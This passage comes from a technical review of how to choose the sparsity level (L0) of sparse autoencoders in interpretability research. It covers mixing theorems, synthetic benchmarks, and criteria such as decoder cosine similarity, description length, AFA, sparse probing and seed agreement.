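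The online post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports the same reversal in a similar experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. The correct dictionary had an error of 0.53 when limited to four active latents, while an SAE trained at that setting had an error of 0.42.

These two results mean that when L0 is below the true value, a better fit at equal L0 is not evidence of better features. Neither result means that designs with a better fit generally have worse features.

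### Why a small budget leads to mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this for two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE that has two latents but can use only one at a time. In their numerical example, both features have strength 1 when present. Only $f_1$ is present on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%.

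If each latent matches one feature, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 without error when only that feature is present. When both features are present, the SAE has to leave one out, so the squared error is 1. The expected loss is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

Now let the first latent lean towards feature 2:

$$d_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the correct direction, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it lies halfway between the features. If $P_1$ is the probability that feature 1 is present alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both are, the expected loss is

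$$\frac{P_1 (1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the error on feature 1 alone rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on the pair falls from 1 to 0.077. The expected loss is $0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$, less than half the loss with separate latents. The best value of $\alpha$ is about 0.62.

The example is a bit extreme, since feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the second latent never activates. If we pointed it along $f_1 + f_2$ and returned the first latent to $f_1$, the SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent. So the real optimum for these data has a latent for the pair and none for feature 2.

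The effect still occurs in milder cases, but it can be small. Suppose the two features are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, so $P_1 = 0.09$ and $P_{12} = 0.01$. The best first latent then has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with feature 2, and mixing lowers the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0089.

A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features, with one latent for each and a TopK encoder. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but doesn't make it into the top $k$. Then the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, so some small change to it lowers the loss. This explains why training moved away from the correct dictionary in the five-feature experiment even though it started there.

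The proof tilts latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, giving it the direction $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$ rescaled to length 1. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. On inputs where the SAE had left feature $j$ out, the error in the plane of the two features changes from $m_j^2$ to

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j .$$

On the other inputs where latent $i$ is active, the error rises by at most $\varepsilon^2 (m_i^2 + m_j^2)$. With both strengths at 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the tilt lowers the error by 0.02 on each input of the first kind and raises it by at most 0.0002 on each of the others. The reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the increase to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error, however rarely the SAE leaves feature $j$ out.

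### How far the proof reaches

The theorems assume perpendicular features, an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights) and no biases. The SAEs in the experiments have untied weights and include biases. This difference matters because the experimental results differ from the theory in two places.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that mixing requires only that features occur together, not that they be correlated. In the five-feature model without correlations, any given pair of features occurs together by chance on 16% of inputs, so the theorem's argument should apply at an L0 of 1.8. But when they ran this case, they found no mixing.

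The other concerns negative mixing, which the experiments show but the proof doesn't explain. According to the same remark, the theorem accounts for it because the average of $m_i m_j$ changes sign for anti-correlated features. But the theorem takes this average over inputs where both features are present, and there both strengths are positive. The average therefore can't be negative, and the proof predicts only positive mixing.

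The decoder bias could explain both. Suppose an SAE has no latent for feature 0, and a latent that responds only to feature 1 has to make up for this. Without a bias, the best amount of feature 0 to add to that latent's direction is the average strength of feature 0 when feature 1 is present. This is never negative. With a bias, the SAE can add a constant amount of feature 0 to every reconstruction, and the latent only has to supply the difference between inputs with feature 1 and inputs without it. If both features have strength 1 and are present 40% of the time, as in the small experiment, the amounts are:

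| Correlation | Chance of feature 0 when feature 1 is present | Chance when it is absent | Best component, no bias | Best component, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The last column has the same signs as the experiments: negative, none and positive. The SAEs in the experiments did have a latent for feature 0, so this is only a simplified account of them. Training the same SAEs without a bias would test this account.

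The theorem applies whenever some input has more than $k$ active features, which can happen even when $k$ equals or exceeds the true L0, the average number of active features. With five independent features, each present 40% of the time, the true L0 is 2, but 32% of inputs have three or more active features. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ must leave out at least one active feature on those inputs, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum even though $k$ matches the true L0. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because it can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on complicated ones. The claim that the right L0 is the average number of active features therefore rests more on the BatchTopK experiments than on the proof.

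### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

An SAE with too many active latents has a different problem. The correct dictionary still reconstructs everything, but so do others. Take two perpendicular features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a dictionary with the directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The second direction is wrong, since it contains a large negative component of feature 1. But $0.75\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_2$ is exactly $(0, 1)$, so the SAE can still reconstruct feature 2, and any combination of the two features, perfectly if it uses two latents. If the budget allows two active latents on every input, the squared error is zero for both this dictionary and the correct one, so minimizing it doesn't favor either. If the budget only allows one latent for an input with one feature, the wrong dictionary has a higher error.

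So with a low L0 the loss pushes training away from the correct dictionary, while with a high L0 it only fails to push training towards it. That fits the results for the 50 features, where an L0 of 5 damaged every latent and an L0 of 18 left many intact. In the 20-feature experiment, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that a high L0 mainly harmed the latents for rare features, and a low L0 those for frequent ones. A high L0 can still do widespread damage, since most of the latents in that experiment were badly wrong at an L0 of 8, when the true value was about 5.

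Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. In the 50-feature model, they started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for 5,000 more. The SAE that started high learned the correct features, while the one that started low still had many wrong latents at the end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixtures learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that is hard to leave. On this evidence, someone who doesn't know the correct L0 should start high and lower it gradually.

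The online post tries to avoid choosing a single number of active latents by training one SAE on the sum of two squared errors, one computed with four active latents and the other with eight. With equal weights, some mixing remained. With 20 times as much weight on the error at eight, the SAE recovered all 20 features, although neither four nor eight was the true L0. The low setting seems to rule out wrong dictionaries that need extra latents, while the high setting limits the mixing. However, the weight of 20 came from checking the results against the known features, which nobody can do for a real network.

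### Why JumpReLU runs stay near the true value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. They attribute this to the training method of Conerly and colleagues, described in the previous section.

The cutoff rule for an L0 penalty may also be part of the explanation. This rule keeps a lone latent on if its squared projection exceeds λ. In this model, the features that are present have strengths averaging 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so nearly all are above 0.55. Absent features have a projection of 0 because the features are perpendicular. Any λ between 0 and about 0.3 (the square of 0.55) therefore keeps nearly all the features that are present and removes the absent ones. The tanh penalty that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used has nearly the same effect on latents this strong.

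BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input, whereas λ acts more like a penalty on each active latent. If the average is fixed at 5, the SAE has to leave out features however much error this causes. With a penalty, the SAE leaves a feature out only when including it would reduce the error by less than the penalty it adds. The penalty also breaks the tie in the example above, because the wrong dictionary needs two latents for feature 2, which adds a penalty of 2λ, and the correct one needs only one.

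This depends on a clear gap between the projections of present and absent features. If features overlap, absent ones also have non-zero projections, and if feature strengths vary a lot, some present features will be weak. Either one narrows or removes the gap, so L0 should change more steadily with λ. A flat stretch in a plot of L0 against λ would be a useful sign in a real network, but there might not be one.

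### The right value depends on the width

The correct L0 also changes with the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. They expected such an SAE to do best by learning the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 did have the cleanest latents, and those with a much lower or higher L0 were considerably worse. Even the best SAEs mixed features, because a dictionary that is too narrow causes mixing by itself.

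The true L0 values of 11 and 7.6 don't quite match the published settings. If the probabilities fall in a straight line from 0.345 to 0.05, they add up to 9.9 for all 50 features and 6.8 for the first 25. Both L0 values are about 11% higher than these sums, so the features probably fired slightly more often than the listed probabilities imply. The error of 4.88 supports this, because removing the weakest features until 5 remain should give an error of about 4.8 if 11 are active on average, but only 3.8 if 9.9 are.

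The dependence on width makes it harder to say what the true L0 of a language model would be. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature is present on a fraction $0.4/i$ of inputs, so the first is present on 40%, the second on 20%, and the third on 13.3%. The first 1,000 features then contribute an average of 3.0 active features per input, and the first million contribute 5.8. The total grows without limit as we include rarer features.

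The 25-latent experiment shows that an SAE's width and L0 aren't independent, since the L0 to aim for depends on which features the dictionary has room for. A reader of the online post raised the case of nearly endless features, but withdrew the question after realising that it was about dictionary size. The reply was that width and L0 are separate settings, and that even with infinitely many features, hopefully only a small number are active on any one input. That may well be true, but because the right L0 depends on the dictionary, it makes more sense to ask for the correct L0 of a particular SAE on particular data than of a network.

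### When the right L0 is not enough

Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested SAEs on harder synthetic data, with L0 set to the true value or varied around it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was active independently with probability 0.00625, so an average of 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the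 features.

The data are hard to encode because the features overlap so much. With 20 random features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, the projection on an absent feature's direction is typically around 0.45 in size. Among the 3,180 absent features, about 40 would by chance have a projection above 1, the expected value for a feature that is present. An encoder that compares dot products would therefore choose many wrong latents, even with the correct dictionary and L0.

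Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's better result is surprising given the theorem, because more than two fifths of the inputs have over 20 active features and TopK has to leave some out. But the theorem shows only that training will move away from the correct dictionary, not how far. Here an average of about 1.8 features per input exceed the limit, spread over 3,200 candidates, so the pull towards any one of them is tiny.

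The result also weakens an assumption in *Sparse but Wrong*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK SAEs on language models, but expected their BatchTopK results to carry over because the two designs are so similar. On Korznikov and colleagues' data, however, one design recovered nearly everything and the other recovered almost nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others, while keeping an average of 20 active at a time. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matching the true L0 therefore doesn't guarantee correct features. The experiment used only the true L0, so we can't tell whether a different one would have worked better.

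Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reach a similar conclusion with data meant to be more realistic. Their model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy among them, and a true L0 of 34. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, and compared each latent's activity with the presence of its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent activates. F1 combines the two and equals 1 when both are perfect.

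The best SAE at any L0, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88, well short of 1. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was in the activations. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision, so the best L0 depends partly on whether false negatives or false positives matter more.

This is compatible with the earlier claim about L0, because the dictionary had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, and that alone should cause some mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso considered an L0 of 25 a good setting for most of the SAEs. This is below 34, which fits their finding that narrower dictionaries need a lower L0. But there was no clean result here like the one from the 50-feature model, where only one value of L0 gave perfect features.

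### Objections to a single true value

L0 is an average over all latents, so it can be exactly right even when one latent activates too often and another too rarely. BatchTopK is prone to this because it applies one threshold to every latent. Suppose one feature usually has strength 5, with interference of up to 1.5 on its latent, and another feature has strength 1. A threshold of 2 works for the first feature but misses the second, while a threshold of 0.5 detects the second but lets the first latent activate on interference. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that something like this happens in a language model, where L0 could be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can avoid this because each latent has its own threshold. The correct thresholds would then determine the correct L0, but knowing that L0 wouldn't be enough to find the thresholds.

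Hierarchies raise the more basic problem of what to count as one feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, "golden retriever" can only be active when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is, so a golden retriever adds three to the true L0. If the strengths of the three features always kept the same proportions, one latent pointing along the sum of their directions would reconstruct it just as well, with an L0 of 1. In synthetic data, we can call the three-feature description correct because the experimenter put three features in. In a language model, we'd need some other reason to prefer it, such as evidence that the model uses "animal" separately.

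All of these experiments also assume that features are single directions. *SynthSAEBench* mentions alternatives, including features that occupy curved surfaces and activations that lie in polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and corners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their assumption as the best case for SAEs, and argue that a method that fails under it is unlikely to work on a real network. That is a good argument about the methods, but it doesn't show whether a real network has a true L0. If a network stores the days of the week as seven points on a circle, an SAE could use one latent per day and have one active at a time. It could also use four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, and usually have two active. Both SAEs would reconstruct the days exactly, but with different L0s.

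A commenter on the online post agreed that we should look for the correct L0, but only insofar as the goal is to extract the true features. Some researchers instead use SAEs for purposes such as discovering spurious correlations in data, and they might want a latent that combines features that tend to occur together.

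## Criteria for choosing the sparsity level

Nobody can count the features in a language model's activation, so a rule for choosing L0 has to rely on something measurable. Researchers have looked at the overlap between decoder directions, the number of bits needed to transmit the active latents, the length of the code, results on labelled tasks, and agreement between training runs. Most of these involve training several SAEs and comparing them, which takes several times as much compute as training one.

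### Overlap between decoder directions

If several latents each contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

The procedure is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. It needs no labels.

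The justification assumes that the features are perpendicular. Suppose each latent has the direction $\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i\, g$, where $f_i$ is its own feature and $g$ is another feature mixed into many latents. The cosine similarity between latents $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i \gamma_j$, which is 0 without mixing. Two latents with components of 0.3 and −0.3 along $g$ have a similarity of −0.09, and taking the absolute value prevents such negative similarities from cancelling positive ones.

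In the 50-feature model from the previous section, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five seeds. The minimum stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to an L0 of 7.6, as they expected.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open language models, Gemma-2-2b (layer 5) and Llama-3.2-1b (layer 7), using 500 million tokens per SAE and three seeds per L0. In Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. In Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models the elbow, the point just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumps as L0 falls, was at an L0 of about 200. SAEs near the elbow also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks.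 At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

The elbow is a less exact criterion than the minimum because people may disagree about where a curve starts to bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some minima are broad. They consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ better at ruling out bad values, especially low ones, than at finding the best value, and recommend combining it with other evidence. They think it is most useful where no labelled benchmark exists, as with SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models.

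A dictionary can have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ and still be wrong. Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi m)}$. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b this is 0.017, while the plot for layer 12 has an axis from about 0.02 to 0.04. A dictionary of random directions would therefore score about as well as the best trained SAEs, or better. Even a dictionary that mixes features can get a perfect score. The directions $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are perpendicular, so their $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0, but each is an equal mixture of two features.

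The average can also hide mixing that affects only some latents. If 100 of 32,768 latents each had a component of 0.5 along the same feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by only about 0.000002, because those latents form only 4,950 of the 537 million pairs. Weak mixing can be hard to see even when it affects every latent. If random overlap gives a baseline of 0.017, adding a component of 0.1 along one feature to every latent raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ to only about 0.019, while a component of 0.2 raises it to about 0.040. The sharp rise at low L0 must therefore come from mixing that is both widespread and fairly strong.

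Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted how far training activations project onto the decoder directions. Most latents are unrelated to a given input, so most projections should be close to zero, and mixing should spread them out. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 the centre was narrower still, but there was also a hump of projections above 10. Based on this, they suspect that no single L0 suits every latent.

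#### The survey of released SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared their estimate with the L0 of existing SAEs. They used SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in the SAELens software library, if the library gave their L0. Most had an L0 below 100, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated 200–250 from sweeps on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Google's recommended "medium" band for Gemma Scope 2, 30 to 60, would also be too low by this standard.

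They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low. The survey partly supports this, but it compares SAEs from many models, layers and widths with an estimate from one layer at one width. The right L0 changed with width in their own synthetic data, so an SAE with an L0 of 80 on another model may or may not be too sparse.

#### Tuning L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to replace the sweep with a search for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ during training. They changed L0 slightly every 100 training steps, averaged $c_{\text{dec}}$ over ten steps to reduce noise, and estimated the slope of $c_{\text{dec}}$ with respect to L0. They then used this slope to adjust L0 with Adam, a standard optimiser.

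The curve makes this difficult. It is nearly flat just above the correct L0, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ takes many steps to respond to a change, so the procedure can easily overshoot. Overshooting downwards is the worse error because, as in the runs that started at a low L0, the SAE may not recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore start high and bias each slope estimate by 10% of its size to keep L0 moving down across the flat stretch. (Their printed formula subtracts this amount, which in ordinary gradient descent would push L0 up, so the sign is probably a slip.)

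The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the bias, the learning rate and the limits on each change all affected the result, so the procedure replaces one setting with several. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a simpler controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target. This makes sweeps over L1 and JumpReLU SAEs easier, but the user still has to choose the target.

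### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the active latents for each token. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits to send the activations at a given level of error.

For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. Choosing one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and we can call the number of bits for the strength $B$. The description length per token is then at most about

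$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For an SAE on GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues use $L_0 = 65$, $D = 25{,}000$ and $B = 7$. Each active latent takes $7 + 14.6 = 21.6$ bits, for a total of 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the direct method loses nothing beyond rounding.

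The formula is an upper bound partly because it includes bits that encode the order in which the latents are sent, which the receiver doesn't need. Removing these bits saves $\log_2(65!)$, or about 302 bits. In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose calculating the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which also means that common latents take fewer bits to send than rare ones.

Making an SAE wider usually lets it reach the same error with fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. In the GPT-2 example, doubling $D$ adds one bit per active latent, so the total number of bits falls only if L0 drops from 65 to 62 or lower. Minimising L0 alone would favour the wider SAE even if doubling the width reduced L0 by only one.

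At the sparse extreme, each possible sequence of 128 tokens could have its own latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives 2,006. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so identifying a sequence takes 1,999 bits, and they seem to have multiplied this by 7 instead of adding 7. With the corrected figure, the SAE still takes fewer bits than the extreme code, but by a much smaller margin, and the extreme code now takes fewer bits than sending the activation directly.

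This case also shows why the decoder's description length matters. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because it becomes negligible per token as the dataset grows, but that holds only if the dictionary stays the same size. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for each of a billion training activations. Identifying the right direction takes 30 bits, so the code takes only 37 bits per token. But the decoder adds 5,376 bits per token at the same precision, as many as sending the activations directly.

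#### The procedure and the MNIST result

To apply the criterion, Ayonrinde and colleagues set an error tolerance and train SAEs of different widths that all meet it. They round the latents as coarsely as the tolerance allows, calculate each SAE's description length and select the SAE with the shortest.

One test of the description length criterion used BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. All the SAEs had a mean squared error of about 0.0150, and each active latent's strength took roughly 5 bits to encode. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The description length was lowest in between, where the latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but this is one small image dataset, and nobody knows the true features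 of handwritten digits.

#### Why equal fit is a problem

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL can't be used to choose L0 for an SAE of a given width, because the SAEs being compared must have nearly the same fit. At a fixed width, lowering L0 normally worsens the fit, so usually only one L0 gives the required error. If we instead accept any error below the tolerance, the formula gives the lowest L0 that qualifies. Either way, the tolerance determines L0. We can use MDL to choose between combinations of width and L0 that fit equally well, but we still have to decide how good the fit should be.

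The shortest description may also combine features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-or-off features, A and B, which an SAE can represent with two latents or with three (A alone, B alone, and both together). The version with three latents always has a lower L0. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs:

| How often both are present | Correlation | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
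|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When A and B are independent, MDL favours separate latents for them, whereas minimising L0 would not. But at a correlation of 0.22, MDL already favours a latent for the pair. It is therefore suitable for recovering A and B only when they are weakly correlated.

MDL offers one possible answer to the problem of hierarchies from the previous section. An SAE could represent a bird with two active latents, "animal" and "bird", or it could have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. The second arrangement has a lower L0, but the first takes fewer bits if the code sends "bird" only when "animal" is active. This is a reason to keep a separate latent for the broader concept, though a standard SAE has no such rule linking its latents.

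The idea of using MDL comes from earlier work on sparse models. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite Dhillon, Foster and Ungar, who used it in 2011 in a method that builds sparse models greedily, and Ramirez and Sapiro, who applied it to sparse coding and dictionary learning in 2012. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Bricken and others, in which the entropy changed direction at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features in synthetic data.

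### Matching the length of the activation

If the active directions are perpendicular, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared latents, by Pythagoras's theorem. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use this to decide how many latents to keep. They call the method approximate feature activation (AFA). Their top-AFA SAE sorts the latents by strength and adds up their squares, and it stops where the length of the code is closest to the length of the activation. Each input therefore gets its own L0. A further loss term encourages the two lengths to match:

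$$\lambda_{\text{AFA}}\,\big(\|a\|_2 - \|x\|_2\big)^2$$

When directions overlap, the squared length gains a term for each pair:

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity in the dictionary. Lee and colleagues prove that the sum of the pair terms is at most $\varepsilon(n-1)\|a\|^2$ in size. This bound is too loose to be of much use for the SAEs they trained, which had 12,288 latents for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The bound on overlap mentioned in the introduction to SAEs implies that some pair among that many directions has a similarity of at least 0.035. Then $\varepsilon(n-1)$ is at least 429, so the pair terms could be hundreds of times larger than the quantity we want to estimate.

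We can tighten the bound by counting only active latents, which replaces $n$ with L0. At $\varepsilon = 0.035$, the tighter bound gives both an upper and a lower limit on the length of the code only when at most 29 latents are active. Real dictionaries probably do worse. Lee and colleagues report that pre-trained SAEs often contain pairs of latents that overlap by more than a theoretical limit, which would be about 0.50 at these sizes. The lengths may still match in practice, since positive and negative overlaps can cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

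Even an exact match may not determine L0. In the example from the start, $3d_1 + 4d_2$ and $5d_3$ both match the length of the activation $(3, 4)$. Matching lengths rules out the code with three active latents but doesn't determine whether L0 should be 2 or 1.

Lee and colleagues present top-AFA as removing the need to tune $k$. Their results on layer 6 of GPT-2 show that $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ has a large effect on L0:

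| $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

Lee and colleagues recommend 1/32, where top-AFA's error is as low as that of the best BatchTopK SAE. But that BatchTopK SAE used 1,024 latents, half as many as top-AFA. Both used more than 768, and 768 independent directions are enough to write any activation exactly, so the low errors aren't surprising. At an L0 of 315, top-AFA had twice the error of a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. Lee and colleagues say it is an open question why moving away from 1/32 makes the results worse than those of standard TopK.

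A later comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026) also found a high L0 for Top-AFA, which settled at about 1,184 active latents, while five other designs used between 346 and 383. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, compared with 98.6% for JumpReLU with 383 active latents, a small gain for three times as many latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that AFA produces a much higher L0 than people usually consider practical.

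### Performance on labelled tasks

Another approach is to choose the L0 that works best for some task. In sparse probing, the task is to predict a label, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, from a few of the SAE's latents. If each concept corresponds to one latent, a few latents should be enough to predict it.

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset, they ran the text through Gemma-2-9B and encoded the last token's activation with a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on them. The number of latents kept is separate from L0, the number active on each input.

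Averaged over the datasets, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while width made little difference. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the highest available L0 at each width for most of their experiments. This is evidence against very sparse SAEs, but it doesn't identify the best L0, because the trend continued up to the highest L0 available.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their own SAEs over a wider range of L0 and found a peak in performance. On the same benchmark, with 16 latents per classifier, SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b performed best near the elbow in $c_{\text{dec}}$. At higher L0, performance fell much more for BatchTopK SAEs than for JumpReLU SAEs. The agreement between the benchmark and $c_{\text{dec}}$ is the best evidence so far for an L0 of about 200 in these models, because the benchmark uses labels while $c_{\text{dec}}$ only compares decoder directions.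 But the agreement is weaker at high L0, and the sweeps covered only a few layers of two small models.

The best L0 may also depend on the task, since raising L0 on synthetic data reduced misses but added false positives. The extra false positives might be acceptable when searching for rare dangerous requests but not when labelling latents by hand. We can't tell from averages over 100 tasks whether each task peaks at the same L0.

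A classifier can work well with incorrect latents. A latent that mixes "living room" with other household concepts may work well as long as the test sentences resemble the training sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on an SAE with an L0 of 114 and tested them on altered data, such as sentences in another language. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents improved the results, so some of the other seven had been making the results worse.

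They also compared SAE classifiers with five ordinary methods that use the activation directly. When they used validation data to choose between the SAE classifiers and the ordinary methods, the SAE won on 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Sparse probing can still rank SAEs, but someone who only wants a classifier would usually do as well without an SAE.

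*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and chooses the penalty's weight, λ, without labels. For each $k$, the procedure searches for the λ that gives the highest average monosemanticity, a score for how far a latent responds to a single concept. It excludes any λ that makes reconstruction worse than it is with no penalty. The rule can't choose $k$ itself, because lowering $k$ normally increases the error beyond this limit.

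### Agreement between training runs

If there is a correct dictionary, successful training runs should all find it. We could therefore train several SAEs with different seeds at each L0 and choose the L0 where their latents agree most. To compare two SAEs, we would pair each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize total cosine similarity, then count the close matches.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used this kind of matching in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* to study how much data an SAE needs, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well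 with almost entirely different latents.

Earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found large differences even between SAEs trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and others later found that the latents that vary between seeds contribute little to the reconstruction and fall into small subspaces that recur across runs. In that case, the runs recover the same subspaces but different directions within them.

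Ghosh and colleagues held the sparsity setting fixed in each comparison, so we can't tell from their results which L0 gives the most agreement. Their theory does suggest that agreement should fall when L0 is too high. They prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, every optimal solution has the same dictionary. The high-L0 example in the previous section breaks this condition, because a correct and an incorrect dictionary both had zero error.

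Agreement between seeds doesn't necessarily fall when L0 is too low, because the loss then favours particular mixtures of features, and every run might learn the same ones. Disagreement between seeds is a warning sign, but agreement alone can't show that the latents are correct.

### Filtering latents with knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests which latents in an existing SAE are related to a given label. With thousands of latents, many will seem related by chance, so the method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that have no real relation to the label.

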